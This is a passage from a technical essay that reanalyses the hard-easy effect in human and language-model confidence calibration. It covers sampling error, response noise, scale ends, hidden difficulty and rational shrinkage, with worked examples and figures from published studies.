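For 10 questions per test, this is −0.0145 ÷ 0.037, or −0.39. It falls to −0.06 for 100 questions and −0.006 for 1,000.

The same approach works for imperfect judges. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed accuracy that reflects real differences between tests. It is 0.61 for tests of 10 questions, 0.94 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. If a judge's confidence rises by b points for each point of real difference in accuracy, the observed slope is b × reliability − 1. The value of b is 1 for the perfect judge, 0 for the careless judge and about 0.4 for a judge like the people in the early experiments, with a real slope of about −0.6.

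| Questions per test | Typical luck in accuracy | Perfect judge | Judge with a real slope of −0.6 | Careless judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 points | −0.39 | −0.76 | −1 |
| 100 | 3.8 points | −0.06 | −0.62 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | −0.006 | −0.60 | −1 |

Every slope in the table is negative, as Merkle predicts. But with 100 questions per test, the three judges are easy to tell apart, and with 1,000, sampling error hardly matters. Sampling error distorts the results of good judges most. A judge whose confidence doesn't respond to difficulty has a slope of −1 with or without sampling error.

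These figures depend on how much the tests differ. If the standard deviation between tests is 5 points instead of 15, the perfect judge's slope is −0.37 with 100 questions per test and −0.05 with 1,000. The kind of question matters less. With four answer options, a judge's true probability can drop below 50%, but t(1 − t) can never exceed 0.25. At that limit, with the original 15-point spread, the perfect judge's slopes would be −0.53, −0.10 and −0.01 for tests of 10, 100 and 1,000 questions.

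### Which results from language models this can explain

Sampling error distorts the comparison most when someone sorts single questions by whether the model got them right, which amounts to treating each question as a separate test. A perfect judge gets 75% of the questions in Merkle's realistic pool right. Its mean confidence is 0.145 ÷ 0.25, or 58%, on the questions it gets wrong and about 81% on those it gets right. Accuracy is 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, so the judge looks overconfident by 58 points on the "hard" questions and underconfident by about 19 on the "easy" ones. The slope is −0.77, the same as for longer tests from one pool. Overconfidence on missed questions is therefore no evidence of a hard-easy effect, since any model that gives its wrong answers more than zero confidence will show it.

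Ten-question quizzes are the next most vulnerable to this error. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* used them to repeat a well-known human experiment with language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level, ten to a prompt. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it made the estimate in a separate prompt, without answering the questions.

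The effect of sampling error depends on whether each point on the graph represents one quiz or all the quizzes in a subject and level. When GPT-4o answered and estimated together, its accuracy ranged from 39% on expert chemistry to 95% on college biology. If each quiz were a separate point, sampling error alone could give a calibrated model with the same accuracy a slope of about −0.3. The slope would be much steeper within a single subject and level, where quizzes differ only in which questions they contain. If all the quizzes in a subject and level form a single point, the artifact nearly disappears. The published percentages are consistent with pools of 70 to 310 questions, which would give a calibrated model a slope of about −0.03.

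Some of the calibration errors in this study are also too large for sampling error to explain. Llama 3 got 35.6% of the expert chemistry questions right in the quiz format, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 47 points. With about 180 questions, sampling error would typically change accuracy by less than four points.

Narrow categories carry the same risk as quizzes. With tests that differ by 15 points, a perfect judge's slope stays within 0.1 of zero if each category has about 60 questions, and within 0.05 if each has about 120. Luck does less harm when a label like "unknowable" or "hard" doesn't depend on the answers, as in *Confidence Bench* and the studies by Chhikara and by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. Good luck on the hard questions then lowers the overconfidence measured on them and bad luck raises it, which makes the comparison with easy questions noisier but doesn't bias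 it towards a hard-easy effect.

Large benchmarks are safe even when researchers rank them by accuracy. The table shows how many questions Michael and colleagues kept in four of their sets, and the typical luck for a single model with the average accuracy on each:

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Typical luck in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT logic | 86 | 59% | 5.3 points |
| SAT reading | 173 | 94% | 1.8 points |
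| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82% | 0.8 points |
| SciQ | 995 | 96% | 0.6 points |

The four accuracies have a standard deviation of 17 points, and sampling error accounts for about 3% of their variance. A calibrated model would therefore have a slope of about −0.03 on these sets, but the observed slope was about −0.9.

Four question sets are still very few. Merkle discusses two studies in which people were sometimes more overconfident on the easier of two tests, and he points out that two tests can't reliably show the overall trend. The models showed a similar reversal. Their accuracy was slightly higher on SciQ than on the SAT questions, but they were less underconfident on SciQ. Sampling error explains little of that difference, which comes mostly from their confidence being nine points higher on SciQ. Something other than accuracy, perhaps the subject or the format, affected their confidence.

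The lifespan test has no sampling error in accuracy, because its accuracy comes from life tables. To estimate the hard-easy slope, Michael and colleagues used the best possible guess's probability of success as the predictor instead of the model's own accuracy. This probability is the same for every model. All eleven models still showed a hard-easy effect, although for some it was small.

### Splitting the questions

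The problem can be fixed even when a test has too few questions. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, tried to separate real errors in confidence from statistically inevitable ones, and Juslin and colleagues describe the method Klayman's team used for the hard-easy effect. The researcher divides the questions on each topic into two sets. Accuracy on one, the definition set, measures how hard the topic is. The other, the measurement set, supplies the overconfidence score, so no answer enters both sides of the comparison. The two sets can then swap roles, which gives two data points for each topic.

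In the four-row example, this removes the effect completely. Getting 80% right on the definition set through luck doesn't make a judge any more likely to be lucky on the measurement set. Its expected score there is zero, the same as for a judge that got 70%, so the line is flat.

In three experiments, Klayman and colleagues still found overconfidence overall, though little on two-choice questions. People were consistently more overconfident in some subjects than in others, "but not as a function of difficulty". According to Juslin and colleagues, no significant hard-easy effect remained across the eight topics after the split.

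Eight topics can't rule out a moderate effect, though. If the test treated each topic as one point, the correlation would have had to be stronger than about −0.7 to be significant. The split also makes real effects look smaller. It stops the same luck from entering both sides, but the definition set's accuracy still contains luck, and more than before because the set is half as long. Some topics that look hard were merely unlucky, which flattens the line. With tests that differ by 15 points, a real slope of −0.6 would come out at about −0.25 if ten questions were split into two fives, and at about −0.5 if a hundred were split into two fifties. One can correct for this by dividing the result by the slope of accuracy in one half on accuracy in the other, which measures how much of the difference between topics is real.

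Juslin and colleagues applied the split to 17 of their own data sets without this last step, and the slope went from −0.63 to −0.42. Much of this one-third reduction was probably due to the flattening rather than the removal of sampling error. If sampling error has twice the variance in half a test that it has in the whole, and is independent between the halves, a real slope of about −0.57 would produce both slopes. Sampling error would then explain only about 0.06 of the original 0.63. This estimate is rough because the margins of error on both slopes were around 0.3.

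They also tried sorting the tests by mean confidence instead of accuracy because, they argued, confidence contains much less sampling error. Across all 130 results in their review, whether the questions were sampled randomly or chosen by a test writer, the overconfidence score didn't reliably rise or fall with confidence. This suggested to them that linear dependency accounts for much of the usual slope. But the score is confidence minus accuracy, so any noise in confidence moves the predictor and the score in the same direction. This pushes the slope upwards and could hide a real hard-easy effect.

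## Noise in stated confidence and the ends of the scale

Stated confidence has random error of its own. Someone who says 80% today might say 70% about the same question next week without having learned anything new. This response noise mostly averages out of mean confidence, but it still distorts the comparison between confidence and accuracy.

### One set of answers, two opposite biases

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. In experiments on how people revise their opinions, researchers compared people's average answer with the known correct probability and found the answers too moderate, which counts as underconfidence. In calibration studies, researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and checked how often they were right, and people seemed overconfident.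 Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They explained this with a model in which people form a true judgment and then add a random error when they report it.

Suppose a judge answers twelve questions, with a 50% chance of being right on four of them, 70% on another four and 90% on the rest. The judge knows these chances exactly but reports them with noise, giving the true probability half the time and each of the other two values a quarter of the time.

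| | True probability 50% | True probability 70% | True probability 90% | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports 50% | 2 questions | 1 | 1 | 65% |
| Reports 70% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Reports 90% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 65% | 70% | 75% | |

Overall, the judge is 70% confident and 70% correct. At the top of the scale, it is overconfident if we read along the rows of the table and underconfident if we read down the columns. In the row for reports of 90%, it is right only 75% of the time, because two of those reports are on questions where its true chance of being right is lower. In the column for questions with a true probability of 90%, its mean confidence is only 75%, because it reports less than 90% on two of the four questions.

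The hard-easy effect appears across the columns, where the overconfidence score falls from +15 on the hardest questions to −15 on the easiest, a slope of −0.75. The calibration curve plots the rows, and it is much too flat because accuracy rises by only 10 points while confidence rises by 40.

Harvey (1997) objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The example gives this objection some support, because its judge isn't overconfident on average. Noise can explain why the answers given with the highest confidence are correct less often than that confidence implies, but it less easily explains why a judge is too confident across a whole test.

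### What the ends of the scale do

The judge in the example can only err downwards when it holds 90%, the highest value on its list, and only upwards when it holds 50%, the lowest. This inward pull is the scale-end effect, and it causes the whole hard-easy slope in the example. If the judge could also report impossible values such as 110%, and its errors were 20 points up or down equally often, mean confidence would equal the true probability in every column and the hard-easy effect would disappear. In the rows, however, reports of 90% would still be right only 83% of the time. So noise flattens the calibration curve with or without scale ends, but produces a hard-easy slope only when the scale has ends.

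On a two-answer test, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%. Juslin and colleagues assume that errors follow a bell curve and that people report 50% for anything below the scale and 100% for anything above it. They set the variance of the noise at 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 points. When someone is certain and correct, the 100% limit removes the upward errors but leaves the downward ones, so the average report falls below 100% by 14 ÷ √(2π), or about 6 points. By the same reasoning, the average report for pure guesses is about 56%.

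Across tests that contain only guesses and certainties, in varying proportions, the score falls from +6 when every answer is a guess (50% correct) to −6 when every answer is certain (100% correct), a slope of about −0.22. Juslin and colleagues found the same slope with a model that also includes questions of intermediate difficulty.

This also explains the crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence. The two pulls cancel when guesses and certainties are equally common, which happens at 75% correct, the middle of the scale. The crossover in the 1977 data was at about that point. With four answer options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so by the same reasoning the crossover should be at 62.5%.

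Noise distorts results more when people rate a single statement from 0% to 100% and the researcher folds the scale. Someone with no idea might report 40% or 60%, and folding turns both into 60% confidence, so noise in either direction raises the confidence recorded for a guess. With noise of 14 points, guesses would average about 61%, the slope would be −0.34 and the crossover would move up to 83%. Juslin and colleagues go further, describing scale-end effects as "perfectly confounded" with overconfidence in this format.

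The weak point is the noise estimate of 0.22, which may be too high. Juslin and colleagues fitted their model to a calibration curve based on almost 40,000 answers, and it fitted very well, with a typical miss of 3 points. But they assumed that the beliefs behind the answers were perfectly calibrated. If people are actually 85% sure when they should be 95% sure, this also flattens the curve and raises the noise estimate. Merkle notes that the error term in this kind of model can include the effects of several systematic biases, and that estimates of it are surprisingly large.

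### What is left of the human effect

Juslin and colleagues corrected the results of 17 of their own samples, all with randomly drawn questions, for the effects of the scale's ends and for linear dependency. Linear dependency is the sampling error that enters both sides of the comparison, and they removed it with the split-half method.

| Correction | Slope | 95% interval | Variation in scores explained by accuracy |
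| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.63 | −0.94 to −0.32 | 51% |
| Scale ends | −0.41 | −0.72 to −0.10 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 | −0.69 to −0.15 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | −0.47 to +0.07 | 6% |

With both corrections, the line predicts a score of +3 on a test with 50% correct answers and −6 on one with 100%. Juslin and colleagues say the corrections nearly eliminate the hard-easy effect.

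That seems too strong. The last interval includes zero, but it also includes −0.47, which is three quarters of the original slope. The interval may also be too narrow, because the split turned 17 samples into 34 data points by letting the two halves swap roles, and the points in each pair aren't independent. Juslin and colleagues warn that they applied one correction on top of another and that errors in the assumptions might add up.

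Stacking the corrections also removes too much of the slope, because splitting a test already flattens the part due to scale ends, along with the rest, before the full 0.22 is taken off. The split-half results roughly suggest that the slope would be about −0.57 without sampling error. Making that slope 0.22 shallower gives about −0.35, which is probably a better guess than −0.20, although the margin of error is just as wide.

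### Fixed cut-offs

Other psychologists explain the effect by the way people turn a feeling of certainty into a number. In *A Model of Calibration for Subjective Probabilities*, Ferrell and McGoey (1980) proposed that judges use cut-offs, or response criteria, to divide their inner sense of how strong the evidence is into ranges, and attach a probability to each range. Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) argued that the hard-easy effect arises because people don't move these cut-offs enough when a test gets harder or easier.

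This can produce a large effect without any noise in the reports. Suppose that evidence varies along a bell curve from question to question, and that a judge feels "sure" whenever the evidence is stronger than a fixed cut-off, set one standard deviation from the point where both answers look equally good. On a test with 75% correct answers, its sure answers are right 89% of the time and the others 65% of the time. The judge learns to report these two numbers as its confidence, then takes a harder test and an easier one without changing the numbers or the cut-off.

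| | Answers that feel sure | Accuracy of sure answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard test | 33% | 68% | 73% | 60% | +13 |
| Medium test | 42% | 89% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Easy test | 62% | 98% | 80% | 90% | −10 |

The slope is about −0.77, and the crossover is at 75% because the judge learned its confidence numbers on a test of that difficulty. The judge feels sure less often on the hard test, but it doesn't account for being right less often there when it does feel sure. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the judge could have known that the test was hard.

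Juslin and colleagues argue that their corrected slopes remove the main support for this theory. If the true slope is closer to −0.35 than to −0.20, some of that support remains, although part of the original slope is still due to noise.

Correcting for noise doesn't always remove overconfidence. In *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment* (1997), Wallsten and Budescu, who had helped develop the noise argument, worked with Au to model the random part of people's judgments. After correcting for it, they still found overconfidence. But their questions were difficult, so the choice of questions could still explain the result.

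### Judging distances by eye

Experiments on perception avoid some of these problems because the researcher can set the difficulty in advance. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, showed people two short lines on either side of a central marker and asked which was nearer to it or farther from it. The closer the ratio of the two distances was to 1, the harder the task. These are the results for ten students who got no feedback:

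| Ratio of distances | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.07 | 81.0% | 88.7% | −7.7 |
| 1.04 | 77.9% | 76.6% | +1.3 |
| 1.01 | 75.8% | 58.9% | +16.9 |

The slope is −0.83. Sampling error can't explain it, because the researchers fixed the ratios beforehand and each row is based on more than a thousand judgments. The ends of the scale would explain about 0.22 of it if the noise were as large as in the general-knowledge tests. Ten other students learned after every judgment whether they had been right. Their confidence began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their slope was also −0.83.

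An illusion inflated the overconfidence on the hardest pairs. When the lines were 296 and 300 pixels from the marker, in that order, people were right 25.5% of the time but 78% confident. With the order reversed, they were right 87% of the time. The other equally difficult pair, at 69 and 70 pixels, had no such extreme reversal, but people were still overconfident on it by an average of 17 points.

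In an earlier experiment, Baranski and Petrusic made the task harder by rushing people instead of changing the lines. Five people had less than half a second to respond, and five others could take their time. The rushed group's accuracy was about 15 points lower, but its confidence was only 5 points lower, a difference too small to be reliable with so few people. When rushed people reported 50%, they were right almost exactly 50% of the time. Noise should push that figure above 50%, because some reports of 50% should come from people who had a better than 50% chance of being right.

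These results are hard to explain with noise alone, but they don't prove that people misused what they saw. Someone who misperceives a tiny difference as a clear one can't know that the pair was difficult.

### How noisy language models are

Response noise is hard to measure directly in people because they remember their earlier answers, but a language model can be asked the same question again in a new conversation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends two separate checks, repeating the same prompt, even with the model's randomness setting (temperature) at zero, and trying different wordings with the same meaning.

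Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best data on repeated questions in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions six times, at temperature zero and in a different random order each time. A model's confidence on a given question typically changed by 3 to 4 points between two runs. If both runs contribute equally to that change, the noise in a single report is 2 to 3 points, compared with about 14 in people. The inward pull from 3 points of noise would produce a hard-easy slope of only about −0.05.

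Changing the wording of the prompt adds more variation. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, and the two sets of confidence ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the robustness of stated confidence, which averaged 0.986 across rewordings of the request for an answer but 0.913 across rewordings of the request for confidence.

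Suppose that all the disagreement in *Look It Up* is noise, so that noise makes up about 14% of the variance. Even if the models' confidence varied as widely as people's, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the slope due to the ends of the scale would be about −0.12. Noise of this size would also weaken correlations only slightly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the usual rule that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.93 for a reliability of 0.86.

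Repeating a question doesn't reveal errors that are the same on every run, however. A quirk of phrasing might push a model towards 95% on a particular question every time, and over many questions such quirks act like noise. Kim and Kang (2026) report such quirks in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. When they supplied a correct answer and asked for the probability that it was right, the model's confidence depended on which accepted form of the answer they used.

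Token probabilities are much less stable than stated confidence. Kim and Kang took answers from five small open models on four question sets and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. After a bare question, the average probability was 14.9%, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that originally produced the answer, the average was 73.2%, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The answers were the same in both cases.

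The whole level of the token probabilities moves, so this isn't noise around a fixed belief. The ranking of the answers also changed, with the chance that a correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one rising from 57% to 76%. It therefore isn't clear which token probability would count as the model's real one. A crossover point measured this way reflects the prompt more than the difficulty of the questions.

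### Favourite numbers near the top

Models prefer round numbers when they state their confidence, but rounding itself adds little noise. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a stated confidence by at most 2.5 percentage points, and typically by about 1.4. Models also use only a few of the available numbers, which matters far more.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct.

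Being right only 79% of the time at 100% confidence isn't evidence of bias by itself. Noise makes any judge's accuracy fall below their stated confidence at the top of the scale, and the people tested by Sun and colleagues were right 81% of the time when they were completely sure. But noise alone would also produce underconfidence at the bottom of the scale to offset the overconfidence at the top, and the model put 68% of its answers at 100, which leaves only 32% that could provide that offset.

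The models also didn't adapt well to a new scale. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence, the models still reported confidence near the top. On a scale from 0 to 20, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than on the usual one, in these six models and a seventh. So the reported numbers seem to depend partly on habit, which a different scale can weaken a little.

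Favourite numbers and noise both produce a negative slope, but noise puts the crossover near the middle of the scale, while a model that nearly always says 90% crosses over at 90% correct. For the four question sets on which Michael and colleagues had models answer for themselves, a fitted line puts the crossover at about 88% correct, close to the models' mean confidence of 87%. Noise would put it at 75% or lower on most of these questions.

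Juslin and colleagues proposed a related test for two-answer questions. Since the artifacts produce underconfidence above 75% correct, overconfidence there would be much better evidence of a real bias. They found no human study that combined randomly drawn questions, more than 75% correct answers and significant overconfidence. Some language models show overconfidence in this range. On 2,000 of the yes-or-no questions from Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 was right 81% of the time and 96% confident, a score of +15. Sun and colleagues generated the questions by computer from stored facts, so the questions aren't a random sample of those people ask, but noise at the ends of the scale can't account for the score.

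### A gradient that noise cannot produce

Sun and colleagues also measured how steeply accuracy rises with confidence. They built their 10,000 questions by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, so that models had to reason rather than recall an answer from training. They tested five models from 2024 and earlier, whose overconfidence scores ranged from +22 for o1 to +59 for GPT-3.5. In a separate experiment, 545 people each answered ten questions from the set of 2,000 and were paid under a scheme that rewarded honest reports of confidence. They were 66% correct and 70% confident.

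The researchers then fitted a line to accuracy against confidence across individual answers, and they call its slope the confidence gradient. It differs from the hard-easy slope, which compares whole tests and has accuracy on the horizontal axis. A calibrated judge has a gradient of 1, which means that answers given with 10 points less confidence are right 10 points less often.

The gradient of accuracy against stated confidence was 0.52 for people, 2.57 for GPT-4o and 2.77 for o1. For these two models, a drop of 10 points in confidence went with a drop of more than 25 points in accuracy. On the fitted line, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80% at a stated confidence of 100% and 54% at 90%. The weaker models had lower gradients, from 0.67 for Llama 3.2 to 1.46 for Llama 3.1.

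Sun and colleagues interpret the steep gradients as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect. They suggest that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data, so its overconfidence grows as its certainty falls.

Noise can't explain GPT-4o's gradient of 2.5, because it mixes better and worse answers at each level of confidence, which flattens the line. If a judge's beliefs are calibrated and only its reports are noisy, the gradient is roughly the share of the variance in reports that isn't noise, which can't exceed 1. The human gradient fits this account quite well. People's confidence had a variance of about 0.041, and if 0.02 of that was noise, the gradient would be about 0.5. This is only suggestive, because the estimate of 0.02 comes from other experiments and already assumes that noise is what flattens the curve. Correcting GPT-4o's gradient for its run-to-run noise would raise it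 to about 3.

A compressed scale is a simpler explanation. The gradient equals the correlation between confidence and correctness, multiplied by the standard deviation of correctness and divided by the standard deviation of confidence. The standard deviation of correctness is 47 or 48 points in all three rows below, so differences in the gradient must come from the other two quantities.

| Judge and measure | Correlation with being right | Spread of confidence | Gradient |
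| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, stated confidence | 0.22 | 20 points | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 0.27 | 5 points | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o, confidence in facts × confidence in reasoning | 0.26 | 8 points | 1.54 |

GPT-4o's confidence was about as informative as people's, but it varied over only a quarter of the range. The last row supports this reading. Sun and colleagues also asked for the model's confidence in the facts it had used and in its reasoning, and multiplied the two. The product tracked correctness about as well as the original confidence, but it was more spread out, and the gradient fell by 40%. If the gradient were steep because the model is especially bad at judging uncertain cases, it is unclear why multiplying two of its own confidence ratings would remove so much of it.

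Compression is still an error, and it misleads anyone who takes the numbers literally, but it is easier to correct than noise. A user who knows that GPT-4o is right about 80% of the time when it states 100% confidence, and about 54% of the time when it states 90%, can relabel its reports accordingly, at least for similar questions. Relabelling can't remove noise, though, and the reports still wouldn't be very informative, because a correlation of 0.27 leaves most of the uncertainty about any single answer in place.

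Compression also produces a hard-easy effect. If a model's confidence falls by 10 points when its chance of being right falls by 25.7, confidence changes by about 0.39 points for each point of accuracy. Across tests of different difficulty, the hard-easy slope would be 0.39 − 1, or −0.61. This is almost the same as the slope in the early human experiments, although GPT-4o's stated confidence covered a narrower range than people's and was less noisy. The calculation assumes that differences in difficulty between tests affect the model's confidence as much as differences between questions do. If the model's confidence doesn't reflect some of what makes a test hard, the slope will be steeper.

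## Difficulty that the judge cannot see

Longer tests reduce sampling error, and researchers can estimate response noise and correct for it. Neither remedy works when some questions are harder than others in ways the judge cannot detect.

Suppose a judge answers questions on two topics that look alike to it. It is 75% confident in its answers on both, but in the long run it gets 90% right on one and 60% on the other.

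| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic A | 75% | 90% | −15 |
| Topic B | 75% | 60% | +15 |

If the topics are equally common, 75% of the answers given 75% confidence are right, so the judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but its hard-easy slope is still −1. Asking more questions measures the two scores more precisely but doesn't remove the slope. Splitting the questions into two halves doesn't remove it either, because the judge gets about 90% right on topic A in both halves and is underconfident by about 15 points in both.

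Juslin and colleagues call this population regression. The long-run ("population") values of confidence and accuracy differ because the two are only loosely related.

### Shrinking towards the average

Most judges have some idea of how hard a topic is. Suppose that a judge's true accuracy on a topic is a, which averages m over all topics and has variance V. The judge doesn't know a, but it has a cue to it, such as how familiar the topic feels. The cue equals a plus an error that has variance E and is unrelated to a. The judge starts from the average and moves some fraction k of the way towards the cue:

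confidence = m + k × (cue − m)

If k is 1, the judge takes the cue at face value, and if k is 0, it ignores the cue. The average squared gap between confidence and true accuracy is

k² × E + (1 − k)² × V

This is smallest when k = V ÷ (V + E). That fraction is the cue's reliability, r, which is the share of the cue's variation that reflects real differences in accuracy. A judge's estimates are therefore closest to the truth when it moves only a fraction r of the way from the average to the cue.

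Over many topics with the same true accuracy, the errors in the cue cancel out, which leaves

mean confidence = m + r × (a − m)

overconfidence score = mean confidence − a = (1 − r) × (m − a)

The score falls by 1 − r points for each point of accuracy, so the hard-easy slope is −(1 − r). With an average accuracy of 75%, the two topics would give these results:

| Reliability of the cue | Confidence when accuracy is 60% | Confidence when accuracy is 90% | Hard-easy slope |
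| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 75% | −1 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 81% | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 87% | −0.2 |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 0 |

The judge could remove the effect by taking the cue at face value, but its confidence would be less accurate. Suppose accuracy typically varies by 15 points between topics and the cue's reliability is 0.4. The judge's confidence then typically misses its true accuracy by 12 points if it shrinks its estimates toward the average, and by 18 points if it takes the cue at face value. Even ignoring the cue and always saying 75% would be better than taking it at face value, because the typical miss would be 15 points.

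The crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at the average accuracy the judge expects. If it expects 75% and accuracy across the topics averages 60%, the slope doesn't change, but the judge is overconfident on most topics.

Hidden difficulty could account for all of the human effect that remains after allowing for sampling error and noise. That remainder was roughly a slope of −0.35, which requires a cue with a reliability of 0.65. Michael and colleagues' results give a slope of about −0.9 for language models on four question sets, which is harder to explain this way. The cue's reliability would have to be as low as 0.1, yet any of those models could distinguish a logic puzzle from a school science question. They may still have lacked information about how much worse they do on logic puzzles.

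A judge can also give its cue less weight than the cue deserves, so that k is below r. The slope then has two parts:

−(1 − k) = −(1 − r) − (r − k)

Hidden difficulty causes the (1 − r) part. The (r − k) part comes from neglecting difficulty that the judge could see, and only this part is a genuine effect as defined here. If k is 0.4 and r is 0.7, each part contributes −0.3 to a slope of −0.6.

Sorting by confidence instead of accuracy helps to distinguish hidden difficulty from a judge's failure to give a cue enough weight. In this model, accuracy rises by r ÷ k points for each point of confidence. A judge that weights its cue correctly has a ratio of 1, so its overconfidence score stays flat as confidence rises. Juslin and colleagues attributed the flat line across their 130 results to sampling error, but hidden difficulty would also produce one. GPT-4o's ratio on the questions from Sun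 and colleagues is 2.57, which is far above 1, so hidden difficulty alone doesn't explain it. The test detects a judge that gives a cue too little weight, but not one that overlooks a cue entirely.

### The quiz experiment

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy used shrinkage to explain a puzzle. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. If overconfidence were a single trait, people who overestimate their own results should also overrate themselves relative to others.

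In their model, a person's score on a quiz is the average score of everyone who takes it plus a personal part, which reflects luck or skill. Before the quiz, the person has a prior, meaning an expectation about likely scores. Taking the quiz adds a gut feeling about the score, which is right on average but contains errors. The best estimate lies between the prior and the gut feeling. If S is the variance in how easy quizzes are, L the variance of the personal part and E the variance of the errors in the gut feeling, the gut feeling should get these weights:

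for one's own score: (S + L) ÷ (S + L + E)

for another person's score: S ÷ (S + L + E)

The first is r again, with S + L in place of V. The second is smaller because one's own luck or skill reveals nothing about anyone else's. (The paper prints (L + E) ÷ (S + L + E) as the prior's weight for one's own score. This appears to be a slip, since the formula gives the prior some weight even when the gut feeling contains no errors. The weight should be E ÷ (S + L + E).)

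Suppose people expect 5 out of 10, the weights are 0.8 for their own score and 0.6 for another person's, and everyone scores 1 on a very hard quiz. On average, they estimate their own score at 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 and another person's at 5 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6. They overestimate both scores, but the other person's by more, so they think they did worse than others. If everyone scores 9, people with the same weights estimate 8.2 for themselves and 7.4 for others.

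Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Six quizzes were easy, six medium and six hard, in a mixed order. Before each quiz, and again afterwards but before seeing any results, the students gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. A payment rule rewarded honest answers. Before the quizzes, they expected an average of 5.36 for themselves and for the other person alike. These are the averages from after the quizzes:

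| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Overestimate | Advantage over the other person: believed minus real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Both predictions held. The students also relied on their priors more when they estimated the other person's score. In a regression, the prior had a weight of 0.28 for the other person's score and 0.08 for their own.

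However, the hard-easy slope was only about −0.12, a fifth of the −0.6 in the early experiments. The students had just worked through the questions and had a good idea of how they had done. The comparison is rough because estimating a total score is a different task from rating each answer, but it suggests that shrinkage can be weak when people have good information.

Even this slope may come partly from the limits of the scale. The average score on the hard quizzes was 0.71, so estimates had far more room to be too high than too low. Moore and Healy found that students who were less sure of their score overestimated it more on hard quizzes, as the theory predicts. But when the true score is near zero, someone who thinks a wide range of scores is possible will have an average estimate above the truth even if the theory is wrong.

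The students weren't ideal reasoners either. The ranges of scores to which they assigned about 90% probability contained the true score only 73% of the time, and Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain this gap. The students' overestimate on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first three rounds to 0.63 in the last three, but the researchers found no reliable trend.

Grieco and Hogarth tested the theory in four further experiments. It correctly predicted how people estimated their own performance, but was less accurate about how they ranked themselves against others. People showed no overconfidence in these rankings, and they were extremely underconfident when they chose between several alternatives.

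### What to expect from a rational judge

Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that rational people should show versions of the hard-easy effect however they arrive at their confidence. Overconfidence scores compare people's confidence with their accuracy, but people are irrationally overconfident only if they are more confident than their evidence justifies, and nobody observes that justified level of confidence directly.

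Dorst uses an urn of misprinted coins to show how far apart justified confidence and accuracy can be. Sixty coins have two heads and forty have two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, the justified confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never. A person who guesses heads gets an overconfidence score of −40 if the coin has two heads and +60 if it has two tails. The scores average zero over many draws, but the person is never calibrated on a single draw, even if the same coin is tossed a thousand times. A topic can behave like one of these coins if whatever makes one answer wrong makes the others wrong too.

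Dorst identifies two conditions under which poor calibration is good evidence of irrationality. Deference holds if a researcher who learned that the justified confidence in a set of answers averaged 80% should be 80% confident in each of them. Independence holds if, once the researcher knows the justified confidence, learning that some answers are wrong shouldn't change the researcher's view of the rest. The coins violate Independence. Deference fails once the researcher sees that accuracy on the whole test was unusually low, because the judge didn't have that information.

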